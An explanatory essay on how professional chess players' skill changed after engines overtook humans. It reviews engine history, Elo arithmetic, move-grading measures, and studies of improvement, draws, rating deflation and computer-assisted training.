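# What professional chess shows about human skill and oversight once machines surpass people

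## How computers overtook the best players and how skill is measured

Chess engines are computer programs that play chess and score positions. No human has matched the best of them since the mid-2000s, yet professional chess has carried on. The International Chess Federation (FIDE), which sets the rules and disciplines players, still ranks human players every month, and they still train, travel and compete for prize money. But their daily work now includes studying with a program that would beat them in almost every game.

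Chess provides a rare long record of how experts work once a machine is better than they are at the core of their job. Players write down every move of a serious game, databases hold millions of those games, and an engine can grade each decision afterwards. Researchers and officials have used this record to study whether players improved, lost skill or came to depend on the machines. They have also used it to catch people who secretly consult an engine during play, and to test whether a weaker human can usefully check a stronger program. All of this work depends on a few dates that mark when computers overtook the best players, and on a few measures of skill.

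### From Deep Blue to Stockfish 19

A classical engine has two parts, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function is a formula that turns a position into a number, with points for features such as an extra pawn or knight or a safe king. The search tries each legal move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, down to some depth. It scores the final positions and works backwards, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) traces this design to the theoretical work of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and to a working program that Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built in 1958. Simon expected a computer to beat the world champion within ten years, but it took nearly forty.

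In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, whose hardware could calculate 200 million moves a second, beat the reigning champion Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. The win is limited evidence that Deep Blue was the stronger player, because six games cannot separate two opponents who are nearly level. AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that winning a match does not establish a higher Elo rating, which measures a player's strength relative to other rated players. IBM never made Deep Blue available to professionals, so they could not train with it.

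The progress of engines on ordinary computers mattered more for players. The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard hardware and publishes their ratings, and in 2000 it calibrated its scale with games against people. According to Bilalić and colleagues, the best available engine on its list was rated 2712 in 2002 and 2872 in 2006. The 2002 rating roughly equals Kasparov's 2720, the top human rating of 1985, but by 2002 Kasparov had raised the record to 2851. AI Impacts therefore dates the point when engines overtook the best players to 2006, when the engine Rybka 1.2 appeared on the Swedish list at 2902. The two figures for 2006 differ by 30 points, perhaps because they come from different editions of the list, but both are above 2851. By the early 2000s, top players were already saying that they could no longer beat the leading engines on a standard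 PC.

In December 2017, the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, an engine that learned to score positions by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. It was the first well-known neural-network engine in chess, meaning one that learns its scoring from data instead of using a formula written by programmers. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the leading conventional engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. DeepMind did not release the program. It published ten games that month and another 200 a year later, so grandmasters could study how AlphaZero played but could not use it to analyze their own positions. In 2018, the open-source project Leela Chess Zero made the same technique available to players.

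Hand-written evaluation was still improving, though. The Stockfish developers put version 11 at 150 Elo points above the version that AlphaZero had beaten two years before. Then in September 2020 they released Stockfish 12, which added a small neural network designed to run quickly on an ordinary processor. Doggers, in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, reported that gain over version 11 and quoted the developers' claim that the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost. Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, treat this release, rather than AlphaZero, as the moment when neural networks reached ordinary players. Stockfish 12 was free and ran on laptops, and the big playing sites Lichess and Chess.com adopted it within a few months.

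Magnus Carlsen is still the top human player in December 2026. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists him at 2804, his lowest rating since November 2010, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura each 12 points behind. Carlsen's peak of 2882, in 2014, is the highest rating any person has reached. Stockfish is still the top engine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* credits it with winning twelve seasons in a row of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Its developers released version 19 on 5 September 2026 and measured a gain of up to 44 Elo points over version 18.

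It is harder to say how strong that is on the human scale. Stefan Pohl (2026), who tests engines on a pair of identical notebook computers, lists Stockfish 19 at 3905. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, and warns that realistic human numbers no longer exist for engines this strong. He set the 3905 as a fixed point and worked out the other engines' ratings from it. He also starts his games from openings selected to reduce draws, which favour White so heavily that Black won 41 of 39,000 games. Testers who make different choices get different ratings. Pohl rates Stockfish 18 at 3875, while Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, shows it at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for forms of chess in which the pieces start on unusual squares.

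The Stockfish developers estimated that version 11 of their engine, running on a modern four-core processor, would be evenly matched with the human champion if the champion had a thousand times as much thinking time. For example, the engine would have about seven seconds if the champion had two hours. The estimate did not come from a match, and many newer versions of Stockfish have been released since.

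### What a rating gap means

The Elo system predicts results from the difference between two ratings. Call the difference d. The expected score of the higher-rated player is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76. After each game the system compares the actual score with the expected one and moves the rating by a fixed multiple of the difference, which statisticians write as K. Carlsen's expected score against Caruana, 12 points below him, is 0.517. With K at 10, a draw would cost him about a sixth of a point and a loss about five points.

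For a gap of 700 points, d/400 is 1.75, and 10 to the power −1.75 is 0.0178. The expected score is 1/1.0178, or about 0.98.

Bilalić and colleagues consider almost exactly this gap. They set Carlsen, then at 2851, against Stockfish 16, which they put at a little over 3550, and they give the engine a "win probability of about 99.9%". The formula does not support that number, because an expected score is the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw. If the total is 0.98, the chance of winning cannot be higher than 0.98. Several different mixtures of results produce the same total:

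| Assumption | Engine wins | Draws | Engine loses | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No game is a draw | 98.3% | 0% | 1.7% | 0.983 |
| The engine never loses | 96.5% | 3.5% | 0% | 0.983 |
| The engine loses one game in a thousand | 96.6% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.983 |

The 99.9% makes sense as the chance that the engine does not lose, which is the sum of wins and draws in the bottom row. This reading also fits their remark that Carlsen would have to play about a thousand games to have a chance of winning one. These estimates assume that the Elo curve still describes real results across such a wide rating gap.

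Win rate and expected score can also differ widely when opponents are closer in strength, as AlphaZero's match against Stockfish shows. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and drew the other 72, for a score of 64 points. Solving the Elo formula for the rating difference converts that score of 0.64 to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Mistaking the 28 percent win rate for AlphaZero's expected score would wrongly imply that Stockfish was the stronger engine.

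The rating formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so a player at 2400 has the same expected score against one at 2200 as a player at 1800 has against one at 1600. Ben-Moshe and Genesove point out that if every player became stronger by the same amount, the ratings would not change. A flat rating list is therefore compatible with everybody improving or everybody getting worse. For the same reason, it makes little sense to subtract Carlsen's 2804 from Pohl's engine rating of 3905 and put the 1,101-point difference into the formula. This gives the engine an expected score of 0.998, but people and current engines do not play in the same pool, and nothing ties the two scales together any longer.

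### Scoring single moves

Play itself improved over the decades, but researchers have to look at the moves to see this. They run each position through a strong engine and compare its choice with the player's. Engines measure advantage in pawns, so +1.00 means an advantage of roughly one pawn, and a centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. Centipawn loss is how much worse the player's move is than the engine's best move. Match rate is the share of a player's moves that match the engine's first choice.

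Of ten moves by one player, seven might be the engine's first choice, two might be slightly inferior and lose 10 centipawns each, and one might be bad and lose 200. The match rate would be 70 percent, and the average centipawn loss would be (10 + 10 + 200)/10, or 22.

Suppose the bad move came in a level position, leaving the player two pawns down and likely to lose. Now suppose it came when the player was nine pawns ahead, and the lead shrank to seven. The player is still winning, and may well have picked the simpler line on purpose to avoid risk. The average is 22 in both cases. This is Bilalić and colleagues' main complaint about centipawns, and some researchers deal with it by leaving out positions that are already decided.

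Accuracy, a percentage score for a whole game, also avoids this problem. A player who always chooses the engine's top move scores 100. Lichess's published version converts the engine's score into a chance of winning, then grades each move by how much it lowers that chance. On the Lichess curve, going from level to two pawns down lowers the player's chance from 50 percent to about 32, while going from nine pawns up to seven lowers it from about 97 percent to about 93. Both are losses of 200 centipawns, but the first counts for much more, which matches how a chess player would see it.

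Match rate also has weaknesses. It counts a 10-centipawn error and a 200-centipawn error equally, and when two moves are equally good, it credits only the one the engine chose. Easy positions inflate it, since nearly everyone finds a forced recapture. It is still useful, particularly to investigators checking whether a player agrees with an engine more often than a human of that rating should.

All these numbers depend on the set-up. Bilalić and colleagues used Stockfish 16, with its search depth set to 15, to grade more than 11.6 million moves from games played between 1985 and 2021. They skipped the first ten moves of each game, which players at this level mostly know by heart, and everything after move 60. They classed a loss of 50 to 100 centipawns as an inaccuracy, 100 to 200 as a mistake, and 200 or more as a blunder. Stockfish 16 is much stronger than the players it graded, but it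 is not perfect. In Pohl's tests it scores only 37 percent against Stockfish 19. It may therefore grade some human moves too harshly, though this is unlikely to matter for the large errors.

### Improvement, deskilling and dependence

These measures help separate three outcomes that people often confuse when discussing chess and computers. All three concern unaided skill, which is how well a person plays with no machine help during the game. Improvement is a rise in unaided skill. Deskilling is a fall in unaided skill caused by using a machine. Dependence means that a person's results drop when the machine is taken away.

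Suppose a player's accuracy was 85 percent before she used an engine. After some years of training with one, she scores 88 percent alone and 97 percent with its help. She has improved, even though she plays worse without the engine than with it. Suppose another player also started at 85 percent but now scores 80 percent alone and 97 percent with help. Engine use may have deskilled him. Their assisted games alone would not reveal this difference, because both players score 97 percent in them.

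Showing that players have improved requires measuring the same player, or the same class of players, without help at an earlier and a later date, preferably in positions that nobody could have memorised. Crediting the engine with the gain also requires a comparison with similar players who had no engine, because databases and the internet arrived in the same years and could explain much of the gain by themselves. Showing deskilling requires the same two comparisons with the opposite result. A decline alone is weak evidence, because players also get worse with age. Carlsen's rating is 78 points below his peak, which means he scores less well against his rivals than he did in 2014. He may be playing worse moves, or his rivals may be playing better ones.

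To measure how much players depend on engines, we have to compare their results with and without an engine in the same period. The comparison is trivial for help during a game, since anyone would do worse after losing the help of a program several hundred rating points stronger, and the rules forbid such help anyway. It is more useful for opening preparation, the moves that a player works out and memorises before the game, today mostly with an engine. A professional who depends on this preparation should do noticeably worse when the game leaves the prepared lines, or in an event where preparation is impossible, and this could be true even if the player's unaided skill has never been higher.

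Oversight here means checking, correcting or stopping the work of another agent, in this case one stronger than the checker. The Elo gap between a player and an engine does not determine whether the player can oversee it, because Elo predicts game results, and checking a move is a different task from finding it. If an engine finds a forced checkmate in three moves, a club player can confirm it by going through the replies one by one. But if it rates a quiet pawn move 0.4 of a pawn better than the alternatives, the player may only be able to confirm that through more analysis, which the engine also does better.

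Professionals checked their engines' evaluations for a long time. According to Ben-Moshe and Genesove, players before 2020 sometimes doubted these evaluations, particularly in closed positions, where locked pawns slow the game and long-term plans matter more than immediate tactics. The neural-network version of Stockfish removed nearly all of that doubt, and players preparing for games shifted from questioning the engine's evaluations to understanding them. This account of players' behavior doesn't show how well they could tell the engine's errors from its deeper ideas. Measuring that requires an experiment in which the adviser is sometimes wrong and the experimenter knows when.

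## Whether players' moves improved after 1997

Elite players were improving long before engines could help them. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, used an engine to grade professional games from 1890 to 2014 and found that the quality of moves rose steadily through the twentieth century. A rise after 1997 therefore does not by itself show that computers improved human play. That would require players to have improved faster than before, or at dates and ages that fit the arrival of engines.

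### Champions and their opponents, 1890 to 2014

The sample covers all 20 world champions from Wilhelm Steinitz to Magnus Carlsen and their 4,274 opponents, who together made 1.6 million moves in more than 24,000 games, according to Masterson (2020), writing for the World Economic Forum. The researchers compared these moves with the choices of Stockfish 8, a chess engine that Nautilus' *Scientists Analyzed 24,000 Chess Matches to Understand Cognition* (2020) rates above 3,200 Elo points. They excluded "book" moves, which professionals play from memory at the start and end of a game, and measured how often players chose the engine's best move in the rest.

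Players' performance rises steeply until their early 20s, then flattens, peaks at around 35 and later declines. Performance also rose throughout the century, and rose faster in the 1990s, when strong engines became affordable on home computers. According to Masterson, players born after the 1970s performed about 8 percent better than those born around the 1870s.

Strittmatter and colleagues also found that the hump had shifted toward younger ages, and they attribute this shift to birth cohorts (people born around the same time) rather than calendar periods. If cheap engines had helped all professionals equally from 1995 on, which would be a period effect, 20-year-olds and 50-year-olds would have improved together and the age of peak performance would have stayed the same. If computers mainly changed how children learn chess, the effect would be limited to the cohorts who grew up with them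 and would last as those players aged. The 20-year-olds of 2005 would then play better than the 20-year-olds of 1985 did, while a 50-year-old who had learned from books would change little. This would move the hump toward younger ages, which matches the shift they found.

Cohort and period effects are hard to separate, because a player's birth year is always the calendar year minus the player's age. If match rates rise by 0.1 percentage points with each later year of birth, the same data would also fit a rise of 0.1 points per calendar year combined with a fall of 0.1 points per year of age. Choosing between these descriptions requires an extra assumption. The change in the shape of the hump is better evidence than the overall slope, since a gain shared by all ages would not change the shape.

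The paper's explanation is that later-born players had more experience at any given age, possibly because digital tools changed how they trained. Medical Xpress (2020) adds that professionals now play many more games than a century ago. Engines were not the only thing that made such practice easier.

In *Better than our predecessors* (2020), a release from his university, LMU Munich, Sunde points out that professionals stop entering tournaments once they can no longer compete. The older players in the data are the ones who held up best, so the true decline with age is probably steeper than it appears. Analytics India Magazine's *Cognitive Abilities Of Humans Peak At The Age Of 35* reports that the games also became less complex over time. Simpler positions make the engine's move easier to find, which may explain some of the century's gain.

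### The top 20 since 1985

Bilalić and colleagues studied a wider group than champions. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they took the world's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 highest-rated under 20, and the 20 highest-rated over 65. They collected all the slow tournament games these players played that year. About half of the 11.6 million moves graded in total were made by opponents. The researchers registered a prediction beforehand that top players and juniors would gain more from engines than seniors would.

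In the paper's results, the top 20 players improved gradually over the whole period, with no sudden jump in accuracy at any date. Smooth curves fitted to the data for these players are flat from 1985 until the mid or late 1990s. Accuracy and match rate then rise until the early 2010s, level off and dip at the very end. These results are more modest than the claim in the paper's introduction that the best players improved markedly in the late 1990s and again in the late 2010s.

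Juniors do show a jump in move quality. A change-point model, which looks for the year in which a series breaks from its earlier path, put the juniors' break at around 1999, and nearly all the estimates fell between 1998 and 2000. Juniors also kept improving after the jump. The jump still appeared when the model was fitted to games with the white pieces and used to predict the same players' results with the black pieces, and vice versa.

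This fits the cohort account quite well. A junior in 1999 was born in 1979 or later and could have learned with a home computer, a database and an internet connection. The top players of that year had mostly learned without them. Juniors were also about 200 Elo points weaker than the top players, so engines became useful opponents for them some years earlier. The paper calls this evidence circumstantial because the internet and strong home engines arrived together.

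Seniors also show a jump, in the mid-2010s, but it may be an artefact. Many of the top 20 seniors did not play every year, and the number of graded decisions for the group had grown from a couple of hundred to almost a thousand by then.

The improvement among top players is easy to overstate. Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the top 20's match rate rose by around 2 percent between 1995 and 2010, whereas they read a gain of more than 8 percent over the same years from Strittmatter and colleagues' graphs. They suggest that the different samples explain the gap. That seems plausible to me, at least in part, since the average for champions' opponents can rise simply because champions start to face stronger players.

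The much-quoted link with engine strength comes from yearly averages. For each year, the authors took the Elo rating of the best publicly available engine and correlated it with how well each group played:

| Measure | Top 20 | Juniors | Seniors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Match rate | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Mistakes | −0.44 | −0.41 | −0.38 |
| Blunders | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.45 |

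A correlation of 1 would mean that accuracy and engine strength rose in perfect step, and negative numbers in the lower rows mean fewer errors as engines got stronger. The 0.75 does not by itself show that engines improved play, because any two things that rise over the same decades will correlate. The number of mobile phones in the world, for example, would probably correlate with accuracy about as well as engine strength does. If engine strength has a correlation of 0.95 with the calendar year, accuracy has one of 0.79, and nothing else connects them, their correlation with each other will be 0.95 × 0.79, or 0.75.

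A better test is whether gains in engine strength and human accuracy sped up and slowed down together, and the match is poor. Engines improved quickly from 1985 to the mid-1990s, while the accuracy of the top 20 players stayed flat. Bilalić and colleagues explain this by saying that an engine has to reach a player's own level before it becomes useful. That is a different hypothesis from a steady link between engine strength and human accuracy, and a single correlation over 37 years does not test their explanation.

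### Younger grandmasters

The record for youngest grandmaster also began to fall in the 1990s. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and players earn it through tournament results. Bobby Fischer earned it in 1958 at 15 years and 6 months, and his record lasted until 1991, when Judit Polgár beat it by two months. By 2002 the record had fallen to 12 years and 7 months. Abhimanyu Mishra lowered it to 12 years and 4 months in 2021, and his record still stood when Bilalić and colleagues published in December 2024.

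The age record for youngest grandmaster fell by two months between 1958 and 1991, by two years and nine months between 1991 and 2002, and by only three months between 2002 and 2021. The big drop came while home computers, databases and the internet were spreading, and it was over before engines had clearly passed the best humans. The record has hardly changed since then, even though engines have become far stronger.

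A record describes one exceptional child, though, and it can fall because more children are trying or because families start sending a child earlier to the tournaments where titles are available. Other age records have also fallen. *Are chess players getting younger?*, a newsletter article, notes that Carlsen became the youngest world number one in 2010, at 19, and that Alireza Firouzja later took his record as the youngest player rated 2800. Children reach a high level sooner than they used to, but Carlsen, who was born in 1990, still heads ChessBase's 2026 rating list.

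### Memory and the match rate

All of these move-by-move studies face the objection that a player can match the engine by remembering what it recommended. Bilalić and colleagues skipped ten moves per game to exclude remembered moves, but ten is probably too few. *Move-by-move dynamics of the advantage in chess matches reveals population-level learning* (2012) identified the opening as the part of a game before the engine's evaluations start to spread apart. It found that the opening has been getting longer and is very slowly approaching 15.6 moves, though professionals often prepare further than that.

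Memorised engine moves could account for the top 20 players' gain of around 2 percent between 1995 and 2010, even if those players understood chess no better at the end of the period. Suppose a player has 30 graded moves in a game and matches the engine on 55 percent of them when she works them out herself. Replacing one of those moves with a memorised engine move raises her expected match rate to 56.5 percent. If the top 20's gain means two percentage points, fewer than two extra memorised moves per game would produce all of it.

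The error counts offer limited evidence on how much of the gain came from memorized preparation. Blunders tend to come later in the game, when players have left their preparation and are short of time, so memory should do least to prevent them. For the top 20 and the juniors, blunders are also the measure most weakly correlated with engine strength, and neither correlation is statistically significant. One would expect this if preparation explained much of the gain, but also if blunders are too rare at this level to show a clear trend. The juniors' jump is harder to attribute to memory alone, because their errors of all sizes fell sharply in the late 1990s. Grading the same players separately on moves 11 to 20 and moves 30 to 40 would provide better evidence than either result.

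Imitation is a smaller worry. A player who studies with Stockfish may learn to choose the same moves it does when several are equally good, which would raise the match rate. Accuracy is mostly unaffected, since choosing a different but equally good move doesn't lower it.

### No visible gain from neural networks at the top

Bilalić and colleagues found no sign that the neural-network engines of the late 2010s improved play among the top 20 or the juniors, as they should have if better engines make better players. Both groups played worse in 2020 and 2021, the last two years of the data, although the change-point model did not identify this dip as a break.

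An earlier analysis, *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (Bilalic and Vaci, 2024), reported from 2.8 million moves that adult elite players had benefited considerably from neural-network engines. The finding disappeared in the later study, which used four times as many moves and deserves more trust. This reversal is a reason to be careful with small changes at the end of any of these curves.

Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and said it had changed his style. Between July 2018 and October 2020 he went 125 games without a loss against top-level opponents, winning 42 and drawing 83. His moves in 2018 and 2019 were among the most accurate of his career, but less accurate than in 2012 and 2013. He may have reached positions that were harder for his opponents, which would not show up in an engine's grade of his own moves.

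The paper suggests that the older engines were already so far ahead of people that further improvement made little difference. Players also have limited room left to improve on this scale, as some top players have averaged 97 percent accuracy over a year. The paper suggests that faster time controls and tournaments played from home during the pandemic may have contributed to the dip. Either could hide a small benefit from the new engines. The data end only 16 months after the release of Stockfish 12, and most of those months were abnormal.

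### More draws at the same ratings

Ben-Moshe and Genesove studied a much broader group of players and measured how often games were drawn, without grading moves. They collected 3.9 million slow over-the-board games played from March 2015 to November 2023 by players rated at least 1500. They compared games before March 2020 with those from September 2021 onward, leaving out the months when the pandemic disrupted tournaments. Draws rose from about 24 percent of games to about 28 percent. Weaker players draw less often, so the fall in the median rating from 1951 to 1928 should have slightly reduced the share of draws.

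Adjusted for ratings, the draw rate also rose by about four percentage points among pairs of players who met both before and after the pandemic with the same player having White, so a change in who was playing does not explain the rise. Before the pandemic, the draw rate at given ratings was growing by about 0.2 points a year, and at that pace a four-point rise would have taken about twenty years. From October 2020 on, 36 of 38 months had a higher draw rate than any month before the pandemic.

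Stronger players draw more, so a rise in draws could mean that everyone got stronger. The obvious objection is that ratings should then have gone up. The update rule shows why they need not:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

When a player rated 2100 faces one rated 1900, the stronger player's expected score under the rating formula is 0.76. If both improve by the equivalent of 150 rating points, the stronger player still scores 0.76 on average. Because the actual score matches the expected score, their ratings stay the same even though both now play better chess.

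A rise in draws does not by itself change ratings. Suppose two equal players each win 38 percent of their games against each other and draw 24 percent. Each averages 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 points per game. If they later win 36 percent each and draw 28 percent, each still averages 0.36 + 0.14 = 0.50, so neither rating should change.

In the real data, the favourite's expected score fell slightly, by 0.029 for two players with an average rating of 2000 and a gap of 200 points. That is equivalent to a little under 30 rating points. Among pairs who met in both periods, the change was close to zero.

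To express the rise in draws as a gain in strength, Ben-Moshe and Genesove asked which rating before the pandemic went with the results that a given rating produces now. The best-fitting straight line is

earlier equivalent = 559.9 + 0.792 × current rating

This gives 2144 for a player rated 2000 and 1906 for a player rated 1700. The table lists these equivalents beside the draw rates between equally rated opponents.

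| Current rating | Draw rate before | Rise in draw rate | Earlier equivalent | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | 27% | 2.4 points | 1906 | 206 |
| 2000 | 30% | 5.0 points | 2144 | 144 |
| 2300 | 40% | 4.8 points | 2382 | 82 |

The players with the largest implied gain had the smallest rise in draws, because the draw rate hardly varies with strength among weaker players. Before the pandemic, two players rated 1700 drew 27 percent of their games and two rated 1900 drew 29 percent, so an extra 2.4 points of draws translates into about 200 rating points. The draw rate rose from 35 percent at 2200 to 40 percent at 2300, so a rise twice as large translates into fewer than 100 rating points there. If club players had only become slightly more willing to agree to draws, this method would still produce a large estimated gain in strength. The 206-point figure and the conclusion that weaker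 players gained the most are therefore much less reliable than they look.

The paper offers some support for reading the draws as a sign of stronger play. It fits the line to draws only, yet the line also accounts for more than 90 percent of the change in White's wins and in Black's wins. This is only partly independent evidence, because the probabilities of a draw, a White win and a Black win must add up to 100 percent, but a general preference for draws would not necessarily have fitted all three so well. The paper also finds no change in the rules on draws that would explain the timing.

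### Underrated juniors and the 2024 rating adjustment

The draw study describes rating deflation, which means that a given rating stands for stronger play than it used to. This would happen if players improved together because of better engines, but it would also happen if there were many underrated children.

Children normally improve fast, and their ratings rise as they play. During the pandemic they kept improving at home, but their ratings stood still for lack of over-the-board games. A 13-year-old might come back with a rating of 1700 but play like a 1900. Against an opponent rated 1900, her expected score under the rating formula is 0.24, but she scores about 0.50. With K at 20 for both players, she gains about five points per game and her opponent loses about five. The opponent plays as well as before but now has a lower rating, so the deflation spreads to players who never improved.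 Results at every affected rating would then look like those of stronger players, even if no one had learned anything from a neural network.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove don't discuss this explanation among their four alternatives, but some of their results count against it. If it were right, underrated players would climb past others once they started playing again. Ben-Moshe and Genesove tracked players' rankings from before the pandemic to after it and compared the changes with those over equally long periods before the pandemic. Over 36 months, the expected position of players in each fifth of the ranking differed between the two periods by at most 0.2 percentile points, and players who started with similar ratings did not end up more spread out than usual. The effect should also fade as ratings catch up, yet the draw rate kept rising by about 0.7 percentage points a year through 2023.

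These tests leave out anyone first rated after the pandemic, including many children. Two juniors who improved together could also draw more often without either overtaking the other. FIDE publishes birth years, so repeating the analysis with only adults would be a direct check.

FIDE itself concluded that low ratings had deflated relative to the rest. In March 2024 it made a one-time increase to ratings below 2000, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove describe as worth 120 points at 1700 and nothing at 2000 or above. The increase came after the last game in their data, so it cannot have caused the shift they found. It narrowed the gap between 1700 and 2000 by 120 points, while the draw study implies that the gap should narrow by only 62 (206 minus 144).

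The adjustment provides no evidence about the remaining 144 points, which the study finds even at a rating of 2000. FIDE was correcting the gaps between players' ratings, and such a correction can't detect an improvement that all players share. Underrated juniors probably explain some of the apparent gain among lower-rated players, but they are a less convincing explanation for the rise in draws at 2200 and 2300, which was about as large as at any other rating.

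The cause is still unclear. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had no information on moves, openings or engine use, and they offer the new engines only as a possible explanation. Stockfish 12 came out in the middle of the pandemic, when online play boomed and players had long months to study at home. Better-prepared openings could also have produced more draws without any change in unaided skill.

### How the elite could stand still while others gained

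The absence of a gain among the top 20 and the apparent gain across 3.9 million ordinary tournament games are compatible. Both studies cover 2015 to 2021, but the move data stop at the end of 2021, only four months into the post-pandemic period in which the draw study measured its rise. A player can also reach a draw more reliably without matching Stockfish more often.

The main difference is in which players they studied. Half the ratings in the draw study lie between about 1730 and 2150, while the top 20 are all far above 2600. The implied gain shrinks as ratings rise, from 206 points at 1700 to 82 at 2300, and extending the straight line would bring it to zero at about 2690. The study fitted that line only up to 2300, so the exact number means little, but one would expect smaller gains among elite players because they had a head start. Top professionals had worked closely with engines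 for well over a decade by 2020, and Leela Chess Zero had given them a neural-network engine two years before Stockfish 12 brought one to club players' laptops.

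## What people learn, and fail to learn, by training with a stronger machine

Rising move quality and more frequent draws show that players changed, but not that engines caused the change, because nearly everyone in those records had access to the same programs. Better evidence comes from comparing players who had a machine with similar players who did not, or from assigning different kinds of machine help at random. Researchers have done both in chess and the first in professional Go.

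A program can help a player learn in several ways. It can be an always-available opponent, which matters to someone whose club has no stronger member. It can grade every move of a finished game within seconds or minutes, while a human coach might take a week to get to it. An engine much stronger than any person can also suggest moves that experts had dismissed.

The same program can prevent learning if it shows the answer before the player has tried to find it. Suppose a position contains a winning sacrifice three moves deep. To find it, a player has to try several moves, reject most of them and notice a reply she had missed. That search is the skill she is practising. If the engine displays the sacrifice first, she sees a good move without searching for it. She may remember the move, but she will rarely meet that exact position again.

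### Chess computers on one side of the Iron Curtain

The first commercial chess computer, the Chess Challenger, went on sale in the West in 1977. Soviet players had practically no access to such machines until 1989, because no Soviet manufacturer made a competitive one and a Western embargo on electronics blocked imports. In *Training with AI*, Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to estimate how much the machines helped. They studied over 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. The introduction to a draft of the paper gives larger figures, 50,000 players and 1.6 million games, but the draft's main results are based on 19,285 players.

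Gaessler and Piezunka used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Western players gained 20 Elo points after 1977 and Soviet players gained 9 over the same years. Better books or more tournaments could explain the 9 points both groups gained, so the estimated effect of the computers would be the extra 11. The analysis also compares each player with themselves in other years and adjusts for age. If computers caused the Western advantage, it should have faded once Soviet players got them too. They found no systematic difference between the regions before 1977, a Western advantage from 1977 to 1989, and convergence afterwards.

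They estimate that access added about 11 Elo points, a small gain that raises the expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 0.50 to about 0.516.

The true gain may have been larger, since Elo ratings hardly change when a whole group improves together. Games between Western and Soviet players mostly avoid this problem. In 93,306 such games, access raised a player's chance of winning by 6 percentage points. Between equal players, this would be worth about 20 Elo points if the extra wins replaced draws, and about 40 if they replaced losses. Move quality also improved, but only by 0.36 centipawns per move, too little to distinguish from chance in these data.

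Gaessler and Piezunka knew which region a player lived in, but not whether the player owned or used a chess computer. The 11 points are therefore an average over users and non-users. If only a third of Western players had trained with a machine and the rest gained nothing, the users would have gained an average of 33 points. For this reason, they think they underestimated the effect of use. But the lack of data on use also makes it harder to rule out other causes. Anything else that helped Western players between 1977 and 1989, and then stopped helping them or reached Soviet players too, would produce the same pattern. Having data on thousands of players doesn't solve this problem, because they come from only two regions.

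Early machines always played the same way, so a computer with the white pieces would open every game with the same move. People who practised against them therefore typically took White. If computer training improved Western players' games, it should have helped them more with White, while greater prosperity or more foreign travel should have helped equally with both colours. Average centipawn loss fell by 0.71 in games as White and by 0.38 in games as Black. Only the fall as White is statistically significant, and the difference between the two falls is not, so this check offers weak support at best for an effect of computer training.

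The pattern of who gained is more convincing. The machines of the late 1970s played at best like amateurs, and by the end of the 1990s the strongest played at grandmaster level or above. A player should benefit from a sparring partner mainly when it is stronger than she is, and the gains were concentrated among players rated below the best machine then on sale. The pattern also held in comparisons of players from the same region in the same year, which remove anything that affected all Western players alike. It faded when the machines' strength was deliberately overstated by 250 or 500 points. These results support the earlier suggestion that an engine has to reach a player's level before it becomes useful, which would explain why the accuracy of the top 20 stayed flat before the mid-1990s.

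Players also gained less from the computers in countries with many chess events per player, where human opponents were easier to find. Players with access to the computers entered fewer tournaments, presumably because they could practise at home. The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, who grew up in Russia without these tools, said later players had "strong sparring partners whenever you want to play (and they never get tired)".

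Since weaker players gained more, the machines may also have kept players' ratings closer together. Between 1980 and 1988, the standard deviation of ratings, a measure of their spread, grew by 7 points in Western Europe and by 15 points in the Soviet Union.

### Opponents that rarely blunder

Human players sometimes ruin a good position because they are tired or distracted. Machines do this much less, so people who train against them get less practice at noticing and exploiting these mistakes. Gaessler and Piezunka tested this in the games between Western and Soviet players. They counted an opponent's move as a blunder if its centipawn loss reached the 90th percentile, roughly the worst tenth of moves. The table shows how much more often players won than a player who had no access to a computer and whose opponent did not blunder.

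| | Opponent did not blunder | Opponent blundered | Value of the blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to chess computers | 0 (baseline) | +32.4 points | 32.4 points |
| Access to chess computers | +7.7 points | +37.3 points | 29.6 points |

Players with access won more often than players without it in both columns, but their advantage was smaller after an opponent's blunder, at 4.9 percentage points compared with 7.7 otherwise. A blunder therefore raised their win rate by 2.8 points less than it did for players without access, a difference that is barely statistically significant by the usual test.

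The result fits the idea that people who practise against machines lose some skill at exploiting human mistakes, or never develop it. However, the analysis used only who won each game, and a player who already wins more of the games in which the opponent doesn't blunder may have less need of a blunder. Grading the move played right after each blunder would show directly whether computer-trained players failed to exploit it more often. Gaessler and Piezunka suggest that a training program might teach more if it occasionally made human-like errors.

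### A button that shows the best move

Early chess computers served mainly as opponents. Modern programs can also show the best move at any point in a training game, and Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani (2025) tested what happens when learners control this feature. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, describes the participants as 216 chess club members with at least a year of training, about half of them aged 18 or younger. They received $10 for taking part and could earn bonuses of up to $150. For 12 weeks they practised at home on a platform built for the experiment, alongside their usual coaching.

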